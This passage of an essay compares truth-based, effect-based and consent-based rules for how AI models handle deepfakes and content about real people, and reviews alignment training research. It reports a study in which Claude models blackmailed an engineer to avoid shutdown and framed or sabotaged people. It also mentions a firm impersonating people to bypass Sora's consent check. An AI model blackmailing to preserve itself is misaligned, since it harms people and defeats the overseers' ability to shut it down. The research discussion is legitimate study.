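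The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the bill first makes almost all unauthorised replicas unlawful and then adds exceptions. Cato overstates the bill's reach when it says that building any tool capable of making a replica becomes illegal. The bill covers tools designed, marketed or mainly useful for copying specifically identified people, and it protects the maker of a general image generator. As worded, it may not even cover an undressing app that works on anyone's photograph.

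The complaint about satire is stronger. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argued that the First Amendment fully protects nearly all the replicas an earlier version of the bill would have restricted. It also objected that the exceptions use words such as "bona fide", which leave a judge to decide whether a joke is real satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out in 2025 that exceptions do little for people who can't afford to argue about them in court.

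### Why the exceptions may not protect satire

Most disputes would begin with a notice to a platform, as they do under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but satire is much harder for a moderator to recognise than nudity. In June 2026 EFF warned of a "heckler's veto", in which platforms remove lawful material because somebody complains. It noted that a platform that guesses wrong could owe up to $750,000 per work. In the committee's version, that maximum applies to platforms that haven't made a good-faith effort to comply. Those that have would owe $25,000 per work, or the actual losses and profits if higher. The bill further limits liability for a platform that reasonably believed something wasn't a replica, but gives no similar protection to one that reasonably believed a replica was satire.

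The committee did include a safeguard that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure lacks. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies would count as making a knowingly false claim. The penalty should discourage some politicians from sending false notices.

The procedure still favours the person complaining. A notice needs only an electronic signature, but to contest it, the person who posted the video must sign a statement in front of a notary, under penalty of perjury. The platform must wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, so a satirical video removed ten days before an election could not return until after the vote. The person complaining could also get a subpoena for an anonymous critic's identity from a court clerk, without a judge considering the claim. EFF says people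 have used a similar procedure in copyright law to silence critics.

Satire also shows why requiring consent doesn't solve the problem of powerful people claiming injury. A senator who objects to a parody only has to say that he didn't approve it, whereas an effect-based rule would make him show that it hurt him. Whether the parody is allowed then depends entirely on the consent rule's exceptions.

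The bill's treatment of the dead suggests that it protects property as much as people. The right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years after death, if they showed recent authorised public use of the likeness. Continued sales of an actor's films would count. An actor's estate could therefore keep control for decades, while a schoolteacher's family would usually lose it after ten years, however much a fake upset them.

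### Denmark's version

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. Under the draft, nobody could publicly share a realistic digital imitation of a person's face, voice or other physical characteristics without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, whether or not heirs used the likeness commercially.

The Danish draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of power or society, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. A parody of the prime minister could circulate without her permission, but someone who called a fake evacuation order a parody could not rely on the exemption. The drafters based the general rule on consent but needed both truth and effect to decide the hardest cases.

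| | US right of publicity | NO FAKES bill, June 2026 | Danish draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Mainly commercial use | Public use of a highly realistic replica | Public use of a realistic imitation |
| Genuine pictures | Covered if the use is commercial | Not covered unless materially altered | Not covered |
| Satire | Often protected, case by case | Exempt if genuine and not sexually explicit | Exempt unless it is dangerous misinformation |
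| After death | Varies by state | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |

None of the three laws would do much about the candidate in the flood video. If he approved it, he has no complaint under these laws, and the voters it deceives have no rights under them. The image of an explosion near the Pentagon shows nobody whose consent could be sought.

### Consent built into a video tool

Sora also offered a technical way to ask for consent. To let the app use their likeness, users recorded a short video and audio clip of themselves, which OpenAI used to check that a real person was agreeing. Such a recording is much better evidence of consent than a stranger's assurance that a woman in a photograph doesn't mind. Users then chose who could put them in videos, and could later withdraw permission or remove a video.

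Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the check within a day by impersonating well-known people. General permission also proved too broad. Someone who lets her friends use her face may not want to appear shoplifting or endorsing a political party. Within days of the launch, OpenAI added settings that let users rule out such subjects.

A control like this suits private people well, because they have the most to lose from realistic fakes and the public rarely needs satire about them. For politicians it is too restrictive, whereas an open image generator is too permissive. The Flemish party's video of Trump would probably qualify as satire under both the American bill and the Danish draft, but a tool that requires Trump to record his consent would never make it.

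## Which rule works better in cases it was not written for?

People who write rules about content usually have particular cases in mind, but users can ask an AI model for anything. One way to compare truth-based and effect-based rules is to reduce each to one sentence and apply both to the same requests. The truth-based rule here is "refuse if false and not disclosed", and the effect-based rule is "refuse if it seriously harms the person shown". Neither has exceptions, because an exception to one kind of rule often relies on the other kind.

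In each case, a user asks a model to make the content or help publish it, for instance by adding subtitles to the bribery video. In the table, we assume for now that the model has all the relevant facts.

| Case | Assumed right answer | Truth-based rule | Effect-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine intimate photo, leaked | Refuse | Help (wrong) | Refuse |
| 2. Fake nude, labelled as fake | Refuse (contested) | Help (wrong) | Refuse |
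| 3. Fake nude, unlabelled | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4. Fake bribery video passed off as real | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5. Genuine bribery video | Help | Help | Refuse (wrong) |
| 6. Labelled satire that humiliates a president | Help (contested) | Help | Refuse (wrong) |
| 7. Undisclosed fake that flatters a candidate | Refuse (contested) | Refuse | Help (wrong) |
| 8. Fake explosion with nobody in it, passed off as real | Refuse | Refuse | Help (wrong) |
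| 9. Private person's real address, shared for harassment | Refuse | Help (wrong) | Refuse |
| 10. Historical novel | Help | Help | Help |
| 11. Restoring a family photo | Help | Help | Help |
| 12. False claim that a living person has a disease, with a disclaimer | Refuse (contested) | Help (wrong) | Refuse |

Some entries depend on how one reads the rules. The novel invents conversations between real people, but those people are long dead, and readers know the book is fiction, so the invention counts as disclosed. The restored photo may contain an ear that the software made up, but the family asked for the repair and knows about it. The effect-based rule fails on the satire only if humiliating a president counts as serious harm.

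People disagree about four of the assumed answers. Louisiana's disclaimer defence protects the labelled nude, although most people in the surveys would object to it. Some people would refuse the satire if the humiliation were sexual. American courts have struck down several laws against election fakes, so some readers may want a model to help with the flattering fake. A company can still decline to make things that people may lawfully publish. The disease claim comes from Meta's chatbot standards, which allowed it.

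### Why the tie means little

Each rule gets eight of the twelve cases right, but that tie depends on which cases were chosen. If the table also included a stolen diary, a recording of a therapy session, a leaked medical file and a secret adoption, the effect-based rule would get twelve right and the truth-based rule eight. Adding four more fakes with no real person in them instead, such as a forged flood warning or a picture of a queue outside a failing bank, would give the truth-based rule the same lead.

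The score also depends on the four contested answers. Without those cases, each rule gets six out of eight. If a reader would help with the labelled nude and the disease claim but agrees with the rest of the table, the truth-based rule wins ten to six. If a reader would instead refuse the satire and help with the flattering fake, the effect-based rule wins ten to six.

Weighting the cases by frequency wouldn't settle the matter either. Most deepfake videos seem to be sexual, which favours the effect-based rule, but one fake explosion can frighten millions of people.

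In all four cases that the truth-based rule gets wrong, it allows content that should be refused. Either the content is true, as with the leaked photo and the address, or the user has admitted that it is false. The harm in these cases depends only partly on deception, or not at all, so a test for deception misses it.

The effect-based rule blocks some content it should allow and allows some it should block. It blocks the bribery video and the satire because they hurt the person shown, though the public has good reason to see them. It allows the flattering fake and the fake explosion because they harm people other than those shown. Changing the rule's strictness can't fix both errors, since a stricter version would still block the bribery video and a more lenient one would still allow the fake explosion.

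In every case in the table, at least one of the two rules gives the right answer. Combining them, by refusing whenever either one requires it, gets ten of the twelve cases right. The combined rule wrongly refuses the genuine bribery video and the satire, the cases where a mistake would most help powerful people avoid criticism. A better combination must not apply the effect-based rule to evidence and commentary about what people have done.

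A rule based on consent wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also block the bribery video and the satire while allowing the flattering fake and the explosion. It would probably fail for the novel too, because the novel's characters can't give permission.

### What a model can know when asked

The table is based on the assumption that the model has all the relevant information, but in practice it has only the request, any files the user uploads, and perhaps a search engine.

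| Question | Picture the model would generate | Picture the user uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fabricated? | Yes | Often impossible to tell |
| Does it carry a label? | Known, until someone removes it | Known, until someone removes it |
| Is it intimate? | Usually clear | Usually clear |
| Did the person shown agree? | Only the user's word | Only the user's word |
| How badly will it hurt them? | A prediction | A prediction |

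A truth-based rule is easy to apply to pictures that the model generates but hard to apply to pictures that it receives. Suppose one user uploads a genuine bribery video, another uploads a skilful fake, and both ask for subtitles. The rule requires the model to help the first user and refuse the second, but the model may be unable to tell the videos apart.

A small edit can completely change a picture's meaning. To test safety filters, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used Google's image editor to make harmless versions of unsafe pictures, in one case turning a weapon into a camera and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The same tool could as easily turn a camera into a weapon. A model that receives only the edited version can't compare it with the original.

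European law now requires AI companies to add hidden marks to their output. When a mark survives, it is good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but a missing mark proves little. The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi would have had no mark, because it was made without AI.

The model can still transcribe and translate the bribery video without claiming that the recording is authentic. It should be more careful if the user also wants a headline stating that the minister took a bribe, because the model can't check that claim from the video alone.

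A model with a search engine can often check a written claim that a cabinet minister has a criminal conviction, but it will rarely find anything reliable about a user's neighbour. A rule that relies on spotting falsehoods therefore works worst for private people, who also have the least power to correct a false story.

Effects are uncertain in a different way, because a model can't know what one user will do with an address, but it can consider everyone who might send the same request. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's answers as "more like policies than individual choices". They say some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse them. They consider other tasks fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

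Harm is easier to predict when the model only has to judge a type of request. This works well for a fake nude, where the harm is severe and an honest user loses little from a refusal. It works less well for an unflattering story about a named neighbour, where the effect could be anything from a laugh to a lost job.

The user's explanation helps only a little. Askell and colleagues point out that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. That seems fair to the model, but it doesn't protect the person in the picture. If a man falsely says that his former partner agreed to a nude picture, he deserves most of the blame, but the picture exposes her just as much as if the model had never asked.

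The request makes clear what the model would contribute. Askell and colleagues treat direct harm as generally worse than helping someone else do harm, and compare a locksmith who burgles a house with one who teaches a class that a burglar happens to attend. Generating a nude of a named woman is much closer to burgling the house, while explaining how photo editing works is closer to teaching the class.

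### A rule in three parts

A model can usually identify the type of content in a request, even when it can't determine whether the content is true or what will happen to it. This suggests sorting requests by type first, then applying a different test to each type.

1. **Privacy and intimacy.** The model refuses to make, improve or spread intimate pictures of an identifiable person, or private details such as their home address or health, unless it has good reason to think that the person agreed. It makes no difference whether the material is genuine or labelled.
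2. **Claims about conduct and events.** The model refuses if the claim is false and its presentation would lead the audience to believe it. It helps with true claims, even damaging ones, and with inventions that the audience will recognise as inventions.
3. **The model's own assertions.** When the model tells a user that something is a fact, it should have good grounds for believing it.

Large platforms already do something similar, since authenticity matters in their rules for ordinary fakes but hardly matters in their rules for intimate ones. AI companies have written most about the third part of the rule, but none of the twelve cases depends on it. Under Anthropic's constitution, whether to help a user deceive someone else depends on a judgment about harm, and the second part of the rule gives a more definite answer.

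The combined rule gets all twelve cases right. The two nudes, the leaked photo, the address and the disease claim fall under privacy and intimacy. The two bribery videos, the satire, the flattering fake and the explosion fall under claims about conduct and events. This result is unimpressive because the rule was designed with the answers already known, and it is easy to write a rule that fits twelve known cases.

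The disease claim also shows how much now depends on whether a claim is classed as being about private life or conduct. The rule forbids the disease claim because health is private. It would allow an article with a disclaimer alleging that the same royal had taken bribes, because that claim is about conduct, although a false accusation of bribery might hurt just as much. The labelled confession in which a neighbour admits stealing from a school charity raises the same problem.

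The difference is partly justified. People need to be able to imagine and joke about misconduct, especially by those in power, and satire rarely needs a real person's medical history. But that reasoning barely applies to the neighbour, who has no power worth satirising, and a label would only partly protect them.

Part of the answer is to read "presentation" broadly, so that it includes how the content would look without its label. A disclaimer then matters much less than whether the content is obviously invented. The neighbour's confession becomes convincing once someone deletes the disclaimer in its first line, so the model should give the disclaimer little weight and refuse. A song in which the president begs a goldfish for forgiveness is obviously a joke with or without a label.

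This reading could still weaken some satire, because the best deadpan satire looks real for a while, and a model that follows the reading would sometimes ask for a more obvious joke. That loss seems small when the target is a private person like the neighbour. A model should accept a clear label more readily for satire of politicians, because refusing it does more harm and politicians can answer back.

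### A caption, a security camera and a dossier

Three requests that played no part in designing the rule give it a fairer test.

A user uploads a genuine photograph of a local councillor hugging her brother outside a pub, and asks for a post that falsely identifies him as a convicted fraudster. A truth-based rule would miss this if it required the AI to check only whether the photograph was authentic. Under the combined rule, the AI checks what the whole post claims, so it refuses to make the accusation.

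An effect-based rule would also stop the post, but it would do so even if the man really were a fraudster and the councillor had just awarded him a contract. The combined rule would rightly allow the post in that case.

The model probably can't tell the brother from the fraudster. It can offer a caption that describes what the photograph shows, leave out the accusation, and ask the user how he knows who the man is. If he replies with a court report and a second photograph, the model can check them. If he merely insists, the accusation rests on his word, and the model shouldn't write it as fact.

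A shopkeeper uploads a blurred still from a security camera and asks an AI model to sharpen the thief's face. The picture is genuine and the shopkeeper is honest. But AI software sharpens a badly blurred face by adding plausible detail that the camera never recorded, so the result may look like a real person who has never been in the shop.

The effect-based rule is hard to apply here because it isn't clear who "the person shown" is. The original image shows the thief, and the sharpened version may show an innocent man. The combined rule works better, but only if a picture can count as a claim about conduct. The sharpened image amounts to an accusation that a man with this face stole something, and the face is partly invented. The model should decline to reconstruct the face. It can adjust the brightness or crop the frame, since neither adds features to the face, and explain why it won't do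 more.

The same operation is harmless on the family photo, because nobody will be arrested if the software gives a great-grandmother slightly the wrong nose. A rule about what the software does to the file would have to treat the two requests alike, so the model's response needs to depend on what the picture is for. The purpose is often clear, because a still from a security camera tends to have a timestamp and a high angle, and users usually say what they want.

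A user asks a model with web access to compile everything it can find about a named woman who isn't a public figure. It finds her employer, her running club's timetable, her car, her children's school and a street photograph of her front door. Every item is accurate and already public.

The truth-based rule does not prohibit this, and the combined rule as first written may not either, because it restricts private details and none of these is clearly private by itself. The timetable helps new members find the running club, but a stalker who also had the photograph and the details of the car could work out when she will be out, what to look for and where to wait.

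The first part of the rule should therefore also require the model to judge the collection, not just each item in it. Askell and colleagues suggest that thinking about a request as a policy helps with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. They also list freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh. A user could still ask for the facts one at a time in separate conversations, which no rule applied to a single conversation can prevent.

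The addition must not cover every dossier. A journalist who asks for a minister's voting record, donors and business interests also wants accurate public facts collected, and the minister may dislike the result. Those facts are about conduct in office, so the second part of the rule applies and the model should help. An intermediate case is a woman who wants to check that a man she met online is who he says he is. The model could confirm his name and job and look for convictions for violence without compiling his daily movements.

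The combined rule was harder to apply to the new cases than to the original twelve. It covered the caption fairly easily, covered the security image only on a generous reading, and needed an amendment to cover the dossier. More cases would probably require more amendments. That is a good reason to tell a model the purpose of each part of the rule, so that it can use that purpose to decide cases the wording doesn't cover.

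### Would a trained model carry the rule over?

A good rule is not enough, because developers train models on a limited number of examples and then rely on them to behave well in cases those examples don't cover. The best evidence on when this works comes from research on other kinds of misbehaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models in fictional workplaces. The model had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the tests measured how often it sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or blackmailed someone. In the blackmail test, the model learned from emails that an engineer was having an affair, and could threaten to reveal it to avoid being shut down. A rule against falsehood would cover framing someone for a crime but not this blackmail, because the affair was real.

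The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in very similar situations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples with extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these examples still declined, but more often explained why. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

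In another dataset, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This dataset matched the earlier method's best rate, about 1 per cent, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

Another drawback of training directly on situations like the test was that it improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Similarly, a model trained on the twelve cases in the table might answer all twelve correctly and still compile the dossier, and the developer could no longer use those cases to test whether it would.

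Kutasov and colleagues' findings suggest teaching the reasons as well. Examples about the labelled nude could explain that strangers are still looking at the woman without her agreement, and examples about the bribery video could explain that voters need to know what happened. But the experiments didn't involve requests for content about real people, and the researchers admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The experiments compared answers with more reasoning to answers with less, so the results don't show which reasons are best.

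The variety of training also matters. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the model behaved badly when it could act on its own. The model improved faster when descriptions of software tools were added to the training examples, even though it never needed the tools. A model that has learned in chat to keep people's addresses private might therefore fail to do so when it searches the web to compile a dossier, unless its training included that kind of work.

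A badly chosen rule may also teach a model something unintended. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. Training a model to help with anything that carries a disclaimer could plausibly teach a similar lesson, since the disclaimer keeps the model honest but may do little for the person described.

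More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over badly, but it suggests that their better methods haven't solved the problem for newer models.

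Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has learned the privacy rule just because the model mentions privacy when it refuses. Varying one feature of a request at a time is a more reliable check.

### When the policy itself changes

Rules about real people change often, as Meta's repeated revisions show, so a model also has to be able to apply a new rule to the same picture. Piao and colleagues tested image filters for this ability. They had people label 62 pairs of images under five written policies. People labelled none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59 per cent unsafe under the strictest, which banned even a kiss.

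Existing filters, which had usually learned a single policy, did well on it but very badly on the others. Many also became worse at following ordinary instructions. They seem to have learned which pictures their makers disliked rather than how to apply a written rule.

Piao and colleagues trained their own filter in two stages. They first trained it to describe what was in a picture, including details other models leave out, without judging whether the picture was safe. They then rewarded it for applying whichever policy came with the picture. On a separate set of images, it scored 72.2 overall, against 43.6 for QwenGuard, an existing filter. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the new filter also learned from about 100,000 additional images.

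This supports having a model first work out whether a picture is intimate, whether it shows an identifiable person and whether the user presents it as real, and only then apply the rule. If lawmakers or the company changed the rule, the first step would stay the same. But the five policies differed mainly in how strict they were about what a picture shows. A filter that is given only the picture can't apply a policy that depends on whether the event happened.

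### Choosing the training examples

Economists have also tried to work out which examples are worth training on. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a trainer who picks some situations and tells an agent how to act in them. The agent adjusts its preferences, balancing its old ones against the new, and acts on the result in situations it wasn't trained on.

In this model, the trainer should usually overcorrect. If an AI is too willing to make degrading pictures, training it to be stricter than necessary on some requests may leave it about right on the rest. The trainer should also choose examples partly for how they affect the AI's behavior in other situations. Both conclusions depend on knowing roughly how the AI's preferences can change. If they could change in any way, the trainer couldn't predict how training on one request would affect the next, and would do best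 to treat each case separately.

Under a three-part rule, a developer who overcorrects by making a model too strict about intimate pictures may find that it also refuses satire and genuine evidence of wrongdoing. Gao and Wolitzky's result is mathematical and doesn't show how large this spillover would be in a real AI system.

There is better evidence that developers can train the separate parts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. The best fixes also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who each had up to eight hours.

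Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists deception and privacy violation among the ten problems. Training for both honesty and privacy therefore seems able to carry over to new cases, at least where good tests exist. That is more hopeful than Lindsey's remark, perhaps because a well-defined failure is easier to fix than a whole character. But fixing each failure separately doesn't show how a model would handle a request where honesty and privacy conflict, such as a question about a named person's real diagnosis.

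None of these studies directly compares a model trained to refuse undisclosed falsehoods with one trained to refuse content that seriously harms the person shown. In the table, both rules give the same answers on the unlabelled nude, the fake bribery video, the novel and the family photo. Researchers could make the comparison by training two copies of a model on many requests like these, with the same decisions but different reasons. One copy would learn that the fake nude is wrong because it deceives people, and the other that it is wrong because it harms the woman.

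More than one reason is enough to settle the answer to such requests, which Mowshowitz considered a weakness in OpenAI's new examples. That would help here, because the decisions alone wouldn't favour either rule. The researchers would then test both copies on the eight cases where the rules disagree, and on new ones such as the dossier. If the two copies answered differently, the reasons would be the likely cause. If they gave the same answers, the models were probably relying on what they had already learned about right and wrong, and the choice between the two framings would matter less than it seems.
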